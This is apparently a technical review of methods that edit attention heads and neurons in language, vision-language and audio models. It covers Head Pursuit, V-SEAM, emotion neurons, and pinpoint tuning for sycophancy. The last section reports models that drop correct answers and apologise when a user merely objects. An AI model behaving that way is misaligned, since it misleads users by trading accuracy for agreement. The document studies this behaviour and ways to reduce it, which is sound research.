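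For example, suppose the stream has three numbers and the dictionary has two words, red = (1, 0, 0) and blue = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On two images, a head adds (4, 0, 1) and (3, 4, 0). The total match is 4 + 3 = 7 for "red" and 2.4 + 5 = 7.4 for "blue", so the algorithm picks "blue", with coefficients of 2.4 and 5. This reproduces 73 per cent of the total squared length (30.76 out of 42). In the next round it adds "red" and refits the coefficients. The first vector becomes 4 times "red", and its coefficient for "blue" falls from 2.4 to 0. The two words together reproduce 98 per cent (41 out of 42). A head that added (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) would score only 10 per cent, because most of its output lies in a direction that neither word covers.

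Because the score is a share, a head that adds very small vectors can rank as high as one that adds large ones. The matching step also ignores signs, so a head that lowers the scores of colour words can rank as high as one that raises them. A high rank shows that the head's output lies along the directions for colour words, but not that the head makes the model use those words.

### The logit lens as a single step

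The logit lens is an older and simpler tool. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended at that point, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Basile and colleagues point out that this amounts to one round of matching pursuit on one input. In the example above, it would return "red" for the first image and "blue" for the second.

Close variants of the same word can fill the logit lens's list because it never subtracts the words it has already found. For one head in Mistral-7B, a text-only language model, the tokens the logit lens returned most often over a set of trivia questions were two versions of "American", "Americans", "America" and "California". Matching pursuit returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", which makes it clearer that the head deals with nationality.

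Both tools assume that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two families of language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. Head Pursuit could therefore miss an early head that encodes colour in a different direction.

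### Country names and toxic language

Basile and colleagues first tried the method on Mistral-7B without images. They flipped the selected heads and compared the result with ten random sets. Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but shared none of its heads.

Heads for country names were selected using training questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and the edit was tested on separate questions. Just over 6 per cent of the test questions have a country as the answer. Flipping eight heads, or 0.8 per cent of the total, noticeably lowered the score on those questions, while the score on the others fell more slowly. Flipping random heads had little effect. Flipping heads chosen by their average logit-lens score for country names lowered both scores equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

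For toxic language, Basile and colleagues had no complete word list, so they used another language model to extract offensive words from Mistral's answers, then used some of them to search for heads. The table shows how many answers a separate classifier judged toxic after the edit, as a percentage of the number before. RealToxicityPrompts contains text from the web, which Mistral had to continue without saying anything nice. TET contains prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

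| Heads flipped | Prompts | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | RealToxicityPrompts | 83 | 91 | 102 |
| 8 | TET | 83 | 81 | 97 |
| 16 | RealToxicityPrompts | 67 | 79 | 100 |
| 16 | TET | 68 | 73 | 95 |
| 32 | RealToxicityPrompts | 66 | 71 | 113 |
| 32 | TET | 49 | 68 | 95 |

Editing 32 heads also reduced toxic words that Basile and colleagues had kept out of the search, by 28 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts and 44 per cent on TET. Editing eight heads had no effect on those words in RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers did not measure the quality of the edited model's text, so some of the reduction could come from less coherent answers.

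The 13 per cent increase with 32 random heads is odd. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) suggests that the random sets exclude the toxic heads by design, so flipping these sets disrupts non-toxic heads and strengthens toxic behaviour by comparison.

### Classifying images

Basile and colleagues used the class names of six image datasets to search for heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They then asked the model to classify each image and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the class name exactly. The table gives accuracy after flipping, as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

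| Dataset | 16 selected heads | 32 selected heads | 32 logit-lens heads | 32 random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 | 12 | 14 | 99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25 | 17 | 24 | 102 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 82 | 46 | 48 | 93 |
| DTD (textures) | 94 | 58 | 102 | 96 |

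The choice of heads clearly matters here, though editing random heads also lowers accuracy somewhat on EuroSAT. The difference between selected and random heads is smaller in models with fewer heads. Editing 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 41 per cent of its original level in Gemma3-12B and to 38 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while editing the selected heads reduced it to zero in both.

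Related datasets had more selected heads in common. The two digit datasets shared many heads, as did the two sets of images taken from above, and flipping the heads found with one dataset hurt performance on the related dataset more than on unrelated ones. Flipping the heads found with either digit dataset also hurt performance on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Part of the overlap in heads may come from the word lists. The digit datasets have the same class names, so the search compared head outputs with the same dictionary both times.

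### Removing and adding words in captions

For captions, Basile and colleagues used photos from Flickr30k and lists of words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They flipped the selected heads to remove a property and multiplied the heads' output by 5 to add it. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's result.

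| Property | Words after flipping 16 heads | CIDEr | Words after multiplying 32 heads by 5 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 18 | 91 | 244 | 89 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 98 | 457 | 88 |
| Quantity | 10 | 83 | 161 | 90 |

Flipping 16 random heads left the counts between 103 and 132 per cent, and amplifying 32 random heads left them between 93 and 102 per cent. Heads chosen with the logit lens did much worse than those chosen with Head Pursuit. Flipping 16 of them only reduced colour words to 76 per cent and did not reduce sentiment or quantity words.

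The large change for sentiment comes from a small number of words. The published ratios all fit a starting count of 30, so flipping probably reduced the total from 30 words to 3, and amplifying raised it to 137. With counts this low, the 132 per cent for random heads could easily be due to chance.

In one example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater", which is still true. Flipping the quantity heads turned "Two men holding a large check" into "Man holding a check", which is less accurate. When those heads were amplified, the caption described a check "for ten thousand dollars". Counting words measures how often the model uses them, but not whether it uses them correctly.

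The effect of flipping more heads varies between models. The table shows results for colour words.

| Model | 8 selected heads: words | CIDEr | 32 selected heads: words | CIDEr | 32 random heads: words | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 27 | 96 | 14 | 80 | 121 | 98 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 23 | 97 | 7 | 93 | 109 | 100 |
| Gemma3-12B | 33 | 97 | 106 | 68 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 91 | 44 | 71 | 51 | 38 |

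In the two LLaVA models, flipping more heads removed more colour words. In Gemma and Qwen, flipping eight heads worked better than flipping 32. Flipping 32 random heads in Gemma removed more colour words than flipping 32 selected ones, but left the captions mostly incoherent. A low count of colour words is therefore evidence of a targeted edit only if caption quality stays high.

### Using colour words and recognising colours

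A model that leaves "pink" out of a caption may still recognise that the sweater is pink. A one-sentence caption doesn't have to mention colour, and Basile and colleagues did not ask the edited model what colour the sweater was. Their search also favours heads that affect wording, because it compares each head's output with the vectors for words.

The classification results support the same conclusion. After Basile and colleagues flipped 32 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell to zero. Guessing digits at random would be right about a tenth of the time, so the edited model either stopped answering with digits or consistently avoided the right one. Avoiding the right digit would still require information about the image. Flipping is more likely than removal to cause this avoidance, because a flipped head lowers the scores of words it previously raised.

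Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, came closer to testing recognition. They trained probes to find heads associated with basic visual features, including colour, shape, size, position and motion, and then asked direct questions about those features. When they suppressed the top 10 per cent of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model acting as judge marked 30.0 per cent of the answers correct, compared with 83.2 per cent when they suppressed the same number of random heads. For InternVL3-8B the figures were 68.8 and 92.2 per cent. This is a much larger edit than flipping 16 heads. The answers are also still words, so suppressing heads that only help to phrase an answer could lower the score too. Showing that the edit removed the colour information itself would require training a new probe on the edited model's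 activations and finding that it could not recover colour.

Other heads control which part of the image the model describes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and looked for heads whose attention moved to whichever panel the question was about. They then forced the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads to attend to a single panel. The answer described that panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. The same edit failed with random heads, and editing all the heads destroyed the output.

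Gandikota and Bau also tried two older ways of choosing heads, based on how much or how narrowly a head attends to the image. Editing the heads chosen by either method redirected the model far more often than chance, though less often than editing those chosen by the new method. The top ten heads from the three methods hardly overlapped, and only 13 heads were in all three sets of 100. An edit that works on one set of heads therefore doesn't show that the set is the best one or the only one that would work.

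### V-SEAM

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, studied two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, with 12,647 yes-or-no questions about attributes, objects and relations. They wanted to change one such detail in an image without altering the rest. Given the question "Is the chair made of wood?", a language model writes a variant about metal, a segmentation tool outlines the chair, and an image editor redraws that region. CLIP's image encoder was used to measure how similar the edited images were to the originals. On the colour questions, the average similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.69 when the whole image was redrawn. Wang and colleagues checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10 per cent. They kept only cases where the model had answered correctly before the edit and the edit changed its answer.

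They used these pairs for activation patching, copying activations from the original image into the run on the edited one, one layer at a time. Information about objects mattered mostly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the final token in LLaVA, attention had its largest effect at layer 16, and the MLP block had its largest effect at layer 18.

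This procedure located layers and types of component. Patching every head to find individual ones would have taken too much computation, so Wang and colleagues used the unedited images instead. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The "positive" heads are the ten whose replacement most reduced that probability on questions the model got right. The "negative" heads are the ten whose replacement most increased it on questions the model got wrong.

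To edit the model, they multiply each positive head by 1 + λ and each negative head by 1 − λ, where

λ = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

and c is the size of the head's effect. They take the minimum and maximum separately for each list. The strongest positive head is therefore doubled, the strongest negative head is removed, and the weakest head on each list stays as it was. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

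| Question type | LLaVA, original | Positive heads removed | Negative heads removed | Rescaled | InstructBLIP, original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76.1 | 74.4 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| Material | 78.8 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Animals | 96.5 | 95.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Vehicles | 90.3 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 90.1 | 93.9 |
| Indoor objects | 83.8 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 92.8 |
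| Actions | 88.2 | 86.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 96.0 |
| Spatial relations | 77.9 | 73.2 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 96.8 |

Most of the improvement in LLaVA came from weakening the negative heads. Removing ten random heads changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points in either model, so the effect of removal depends on which heads are removed. Wang and colleagues did not rescale random heads, which would have been the matching control for their main edit.

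They chose and tested the heads on the same questions, but this probably explains little of the gain. LLaVA's average accuracy on the full set was 83.6 per cent before the edit, 88.4 per cent when they chose the heads using a random 20 per cent of the questions, and 89.1 per cent when they used all the questions.

A more serious concern is that the edit may partly correct a habit of answering "yes" or "no". Three heads in LLaVA's last three layers are on the negative list for all seven question types, which suggests that they have little to do with any particular property. On POPE, a separate set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The published accuracy and recall imply slightly more false alarms on two of POPE's three parts, as one would expect if the edited model answered "yes" more often.

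COCO-QA avoids this problem because its questions have open answers. With the same heads and scaling factors, accuracy on its colour questions rose from 80.5 to 82.4 per cent in LLaVA and from 65.5 to 68.5 per cent in InstructBLIP. These gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that the edit improves answers about colour.

Four of InstructBLIP's ten positive heads for colour are also on its negative list for colour, although Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as mutually exclusive. These heads help with some questions and hurt with others, so a single scaling factor can't be right for both.

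### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Neither Head Pursuit nor V-SEAM compares its edits with a fine-tuned model. The controls in Head Pursuit support the claim that its edits are specific, since editing random heads rarely has the same effect without ruining the output, but they are not evidence that flipping heads is better than training. One could fine-tune LLaVA with LoRA on captions without colour words, then compare the number of remaining colour words and the caption quality with the results in the tables above. For V-SEAM, one could fine-tune the model on the yes-or-no questions, since the method already needs questions with known answers to choose its heads.

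The closest comparison is for ResiDual, a related method that Maiorca describes in the same thesis. In CLIP-like image classifiers, ResiDual finds the main directions in which the output of each head and MLP block varies, and trains a scaling factor for each. Its accuracy over ten datasets averaged 88, 90 and 92 per cent on three models, and on most datasets it was close to that of full fine-tuning of the image encoder. Training only one weight per head, which is nearer to what Head Pursuit does, gave 76 and 84 per cent on the two models where Maiorca and colleagues tried it, up from 59 and 70 per cent without editing.

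But a trained linear transformation of the encoder's final output scored 86, 89 and 91 per cent, nearly as high as ResiDual. Editing inside the model had a clear advantage mainly on house numbers, where it was 9 to 16 points ahead. ResiDual adjusts components throughout the encoder, so its results show that scaling activations can come close to fine-tuning, but not that scaling a few selected heads can.

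## Neurons that respond to emotion in speech

A single attention head can help with some inputs and hurt with others, as four of InstructBLIP's colour heads did, so no single scaling factor suits every input. A neuron in an MLP block is a finer target. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for neurons tied to particular emotions in three models that accept speech, Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Turning off 0.5 per cent of a model's neurons lowered its recognition of one emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points and left the other emotions nearly unchanged. Amplifying the same neurons raised recognition by only 2 to 3 points.

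### From a recording to a neuron

Audio Flamingo 3 joins an audio encoder, Whisper-large-v3, to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, according to the emotion recognition benchmark *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026). The language model processes the encoder's vectors, or audio tokens, in the same sequence as the tokens of the written question. Tone of voice and spoken words therefore reach the language model together, so a neuron that is active on sad recordings may be responding to sad words.

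The MLP blocks in these models compute

output = W(g ⊙ v), where g = SiLU(u)

Here u and v are two vectors that the block derives from the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function that brings most negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The entry gₙ is the gate of neuron n. The neuron adds gₙvₙ times column n of W to the stream, so it can only move the stream forwards or backwards along one fixed direction, whereas a head can write in many directions. Setting the gate to zero removes exactly this term, and multiplying the gate by 1 + α strengthens it.

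Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads and 18,944 neurons, for a total of 784 heads and about 530,000 neurons. Even an edit to 0.5 per cent of the neurons changes about 2,650 of them for each emotion.

### Four ways to choose neurons

Zhao and colleagues used three sets of recordings: IEMOCAP (acted dialogue), MELD (television) and MSP-Podcast. The model had to choose among five emotions by giving an option number, and the researchers shuffled the options for every clip. They recorded the gates only on clips that the model classified correctly. For each neuron and each emotion e, they calculated a firing rate P(e), the share of token positions at which the gate was above zero. Four selectors turn these rates into a ranking:

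- **Frequency** (LAP) is P(e) itself.
- **Entropy** (LAPE) is −Σ q(e) log q(e), where q(e) = P(e) / Σ P(e′). A low value means that the firing is concentrated on few emotions.
- **Mean difference** (MAD) is |P(e) − P̄|, where P̄ is the neuron's average rate over all emotions.
- **Contrast** (ConAct) is the neuron's highest rate minus its second highest. It counts only towards the emotion with the highest rate, and the score for every other emotion is zero.

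Suppose there are only three emotions and the task is to find the best neuron for anger.

| Neuron | P(anger) | P(sadness) | P(joy) | Entropy | Mean difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The frequency selector picks neuron A, which is active on almost everything, and the entropy selector picks D, which hardly ever fires. Mean difference picks B, which separates anger from joy but barely from sadness, and contrast picks C. Because mean difference ignores the sign of the difference, it can also pick a neuron that fires unusually rarely for anger, and amplifying that neuron might work against the intended effect.

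### Turning the neurons off and up

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets. In each pair, the first number is for clips of the emotion whose neurons were edited and the second is for clips of the other emotions. The random control used five sets of the same size.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni, off | Kimi-Audio, off | Audio Flamingo 3, off | Qwen2.5-Omni, up | Kimi-Audio, up | Audio Flamingo 3, up |
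|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 | +0.1 / 0.0 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 | +0.4 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 |
| Mean difference | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 | +2.5 / −0.3 | +2.3 / −0.7 | +3.0 / −0.4 |
| Contrast | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.6 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 | +2.7 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −0.4 | +3.4 / −0.7 |

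The published breakdown contains some mistakes, so differences of a few tenths mean little. For example, the frequency and entropy results for amplification on MSP-Podcast are identical for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3.

Selecting neurons by frequency failed in all three models. In Audio Flamingo 3, the selected neurons were ones the model needs for the whole task, and removing them cut accuracy to about 18 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among five options. Selecting by entropy had some specific effect in Audio Flamingo 3 and almost none in the other two models. Mean difference and contrast worked in every model.

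Removing random neurons is a weak control here, since most neurons probably have little to do with the task. Removing the neurons for other emotions is a stricter control, because the researchers chose them by the same rule and in the same number. Removing the "sadness" neurons does not reduce recognition of anger much, which is good evidence that it matters which neurons are removed.

It is less clear what the neurons respond to. On clips that the model classified correctly, the speaker's emotion and the model's answer are always the same, so firing rates cannot show whether a neuron responds to an angry voice or helps to choose the answer "anger". Shuffling the options rules out neurons tied to a particular option number, but not neurons tied to an answer category. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, raise the possibility that neurons in late layers are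 tied to the answer category. They also found that neurons selected on speech affect the recognition of emotion in faces. In Qwen2.5-Omni, turning off the speech neurons for an emotion lowered recognition of that emotion in photos by 7.2 points, and of other emotions by 0.7. Those neurons cannot depend only on the sound of a voice, but they could help either to perceive emotion or to choose an answer.

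Amplification seems to shift the model's answers more than it improves recognition. The model answers with the amplified emotion more often, which helps on clips of that emotion and hurts on the rest. Each test set has equal numbers of clips for five emotions, so the effect on overall accuracy is (target + 4 × others) / 5, or about 0.1 points in each model for the contrast neurons.

The gain of 2 to 3 points also can't be achieved in practice, because choosing which neurons to amplify requires knowing the right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried three methods that need no label. One amplifies the neurons for the model's own first answer, another weights each emotion's neurons by how active they are on the clip, and the third amplifies all the emotion neurons. The best average gains were 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.0 for Audio Flamingo 3. Doubling all the emotion neurons in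 Kimi-Audio lowered its score by 3.2 points.

Part of the difference between turning neurons off and turning them up comes from the size of the edit. Zhao and colleagues removed neurons completely but amplified them by only half. On speech, removal lowered recognition of the target emotion by 14.9 points in Gemma-4-12B, 5.3 in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 11.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni, while amplification raised it by 10.5, 3.9 and 3.7 points. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, amplification would have half the effect of removal, but it had more than half in two of the three models. Amplification therefore changes how often a model names an emotion about as dependably as removal does, but it is a much less dependable way to improve the model.

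### Do the neurons carry over?

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between datasets only in Qwen2.5-Omni, where they chose neurons with the contrast selector and turned them off. Neurons found on one dataset still affected the matching emotion on the others, but the strength of the effect varied with the pair of datasets and the direction of transfer. The neurons for "neutral" transferred worst.

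Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, repeated the search in eight languages and tested the neurons they found on those and four more. The sets for the same emotion hardly overlapped between languages. For most pairs of languages, less than 10 per cent of the distinct neurons in the two sets combined appeared in both. Yet many sets also worked in languages that were not used to find them. In Kimi-Audio, turning off the English neurons lowered recognition of the target emotion in the four new languages by 12.8 points more than it lowered recognition of other emotions. The difference was 15.0 points for the Urdu neurons and 19.3 for neurons selected on all eight languages together. Some sets, such as the Polish neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, did not transfer at all.

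Different sets of neurons can therefore produce similar effects, as different sets of gaze heads did. The recordings for each language came from a single collection, so the low overlap may reflect differences in recording style as much as differences in language.

### Controlling emotion in generated speech

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to voice conversion. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio a neutral recording and an instruction to make it sound happy, angry, sad or surprised without changing the words.

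The models often fail at this, so the researchers chose neurons using only conversions that passed two checks. A classifier, emotion2vec, had to detect the target emotion, and the word error rate could not exceed 15 per cent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. They kept up to 50 successful conversions per emotion and again selected 0.5 per cent of the neurons. Since the instruction names the target emotion, some of these neurons may respond to the instruction rather than to the voice.

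To evaluate the edit, they measured how often two judges, emotion2vec and the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni, detected the target emotion. The table shows the results of doubling the contrast neurons, averaged over the four emotions. Each pair lists the emotion2vec figure first, then the Qwen3-Omni figure.

| Model | Match before (%) | Target emotion's neurons | Other emotions' neurons | Random neurons | Word error rate (%) |
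|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.1 / 11.9 | +4.3 / +3.6 | +0.3 / −0.1 | +0.5 / 0.0 | 19.0 → 29.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.1 / 7.9 | −0.2 / +0.4 | −0.1 / +0.1 | −0.1 / +0.1 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 25.1 / 15.6 | +1.2 / +7.7 | −0.2 / +1.0 | −0.8 / −0.1 | 2.8 → 4.7 |

The edit had a specific effect in Qwen2.5-Omni and practically no effect in MiniCPM-o. It also had an effect in Kimi-Audio, but the size of that effect depends heavily on the judge. The judges' scores also differ for the unedited models. For happy speech from Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion2vec rated 45.4 per cent of cases as a match and Qwen3-Omni rated 10.1 per cent.

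Mean difference came second in Qwen2.5-Omni, with gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points. Entropy failed again because amplifying another emotion's neurons raised the match rate more than amplifying the target emotion's own. Turning off the contrast neurons made the target emotion less frequent, so here too, amplifying them and turning them off had opposite effects.

Stronger edits cause more word errors. Tripling the neurons' activations in Qwen2.5-Omni raised the match rate by 8.9 points according to one judge and 20.7 according to the other, but the word error rate reached 204 per cent, which is possible only if the model adds many words. When the activations were increased by 30 to 50 per cent, the error rate stayed below 21 per cent, but the match rate rose by at most 2 points. An automatic score for naturalness hardly changed at moderate strengths. Zhao and colleagues calculated the error rate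 from the text the model writes alongside its speech, so it would not count a word that the model wrote correctly but pronounced badly.

Twenty listeners compared pairs of recordings from Qwen2.5-Omni and chose the one that better matched the target emotion. They chose the edited version 62 per cent of the time and the original 27 per cent. This is the best evidence that the change is audible, though the listeners were not asked about changes to the words. With speakers who were not in the search, the effect stayed strong for anger but almost vanished for happiness. The same procedure failed in the part of Qwen2.5-Omni that turns the language model's output into sound.

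### Prompting and fine-tuning

Neither the recognition study nor the voice-conversion study included a trained model for comparison. Their only baselines are the random edits and the unedited model with an ordinary prompt, so they don't show that editing neurons is better than fine-tuning.

For recognition, better prompting alone helps more than the label-free edits. *Plug-and-Play Emotion Graphs for Compositional Prompting in Zero-Shot Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that a structured prompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 57.0 to 65.3 per cent, and Kimi-Audio's by 7.2 points. Training probably still has an advantage over prompting. Zhang and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio with five prompts, and even with the best one, both models did worse than purpose-trained classifiers on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison.

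*Steering Speech-Language Models* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compares an activation edit with LoRA. The edit adds a vector for the task of recognising emotion to the entire residual stream at one layer, and can be applied without knowing the right answer. On IEMOCAP with four emotions, Qwen2-Audio scored 70.0 per cent with a prompt, 74.2 with a prompt and the vector, and 75.3 with LoRA. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 44.0, 45.8 and 43.9 respectively. LoRA was at a disadvantage because it was trained on very few clips and received the audio without any written instruction.

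For generated speech, the closest comparison is *EmoShift* by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), which used the same collection of emotional recordings and emotion2vec for evaluation. Its model was CosyVoice, which converts text to speech.

| Version of CosyVoice | Trained parameters | Emotion match (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a prompt | 0 | 69.7 | 7.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 311 million | 69.7 | 8.8 |
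| Added steering layer | 10 million | 74.3 | 7.9 |

The added layer did better than full fine-tuning, but it applies a trained matrix for each emotion to the model's whole output vector rather than selecting neurons. Fine-tuning did improve similarity to the original speaker, from 82 to 92 on the study's scale. It may have taught the model to imitate the recordings in general rather than to express the emotion more clearly.

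A direct test would compare the neuron edits with LoRA trained on the same 50 successful conversions per emotion that Zhao and colleagues used to find their neurons. Emotion match should be compared at an equal word error rate, so that neither method scores higher just by making a stronger change.

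## Attention heads that make a model yield to a user's objection

None of the emotion studies compared its neuron edits with a trained model. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers selected about 4 per cent of a model's attention heads and trained only those. Their method, pinpoint tuning, made Llama-2 and Mistral models keep their correct answers more often than full fine-tuning did, with less damage to other abilities. But training randomly chosen heads gave about four fifths of the improvement.

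### The "Are you sure?" test

Sycophancy can mean flattery, agreement with a stated opinion or backing down under pressure, so a result applies only to the kind tested. Chen and colleagues used the SycophancyEval benchmark, which takes questions from five datasets on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The model answers a question, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model responds and then gives a final answer. The user's objection includes no argument or alternative answer.

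Both measures use only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Confidence is the percentage of these questions on which it does not admit a mistake, and truthfulness is the percentage on which its final answer is still correct. The chat version of Llama-2-13B scored 0.08% for confidence and 18.89% for truthfulness. It apologised almost every time and abandoned 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers.

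Some later models yield about as often as these older ones. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used a stronger objection in which the user also proposes a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave up an average of 70.5 per cent of its correct answers across four datasets, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1 per cent.

### Finding the heads with path patching

The search uses pairs of conversations that differ in one place. In the reference version the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and in the counterfactual version "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" For each head, path patching has three steps:

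1. Run the model on both versions and save the output of every head.
2. Run the reference version again, but replace this head's output at the last token with its output from the counterfactual version. Hold every other head at its saved reference value and let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Measure how much the model's preference for apologising has changed.

In ordinary activation patching, replacing a head's output also changes the outputs of later heads. Path patching holds those later outputs fixed, so it measures only the effect a head has directly or through MLP blocks. It therefore gives a low score to a head that detects the objection and passes this information to a later head that triggers the apology.

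The preference for apologising is

F = y(apology) / (y(apology) + y(refusal))

where y is the model's normalised score for the first token of "Apologies" or of "Yes" (as in "Yes, I'm sure"). The head's score is the relative change in F, averaged over all the pairs:

s = (F_patched − F_original) / F_original

If replacing a head's output lowers F from 0.80 to 0.76, the head's score is −5 per cent. In Llama-2-13B, the two heads that Chen and colleagues single out had scores of −5.1 and −3.8 per cent, and most heads had almost no effect.

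Since F depends on the first word of the reply, the search finds heads that make the model apologise, which may not be the ones that make it change its answer. Chen and colleagues checked both effects by knocking out the top heads one after another, replacing each head's output with its average on the counterfactual conversations. The apology rate fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Accuracy after the objection rose from 30 per cent to 40 or 44 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 49 before the objection. The heads therefore cause most of the apologies and a good part of the changed answers, although Chen and colleagues did not compare these results with knocking out random heads. The heads also give the objection 46 per cent of their attention on average, against 15 per cent for other heads.

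### Training only the selected heads

Chen and colleagues then trained the top 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in the 13-billion model and 192 in the 70-billion model. They found the number for Llama-2-13B by trial and scaled it for the others. Some later methods instead learn which heads to edit. For each head, they trained its output block and its query, key and value matrices, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, groups of heads share their keys and values, so Chen and colleagues trained only the query matrices and output blocks.

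In some of the training conversations, the assistant gives a correct answer and stands by it after the user objects. In the rest, it gives a wrong answer, then apologises and corrects it. Full fine-tuning used the same data. The table also shows percentage scores on StrategyQA (reasoning), GSM8K (arithmetic) and HumanEval (programming), and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on web text.

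| Model | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL divergence | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.1 | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.0494 | 6.74 billion |
| Pinpoint tuning | 70.7 | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 0.0043 | 67 million |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 | – | – |
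| Full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 0.0476 | 13.0 billion |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 0.0026 | 168 million |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2 | 23.7 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.5 | 86.1 | 56.0 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.0560 | 69.0 billion |
| Pinpoint tuning | 82.5 | 91.3 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 0.0035 | 403 million |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 | – | – |
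| Full fine-tuning | 52.5 | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 0.1046 | 7.24 billion |
| Pinpoint tuning | 69.7 | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 | 0.0008 | 34 million |

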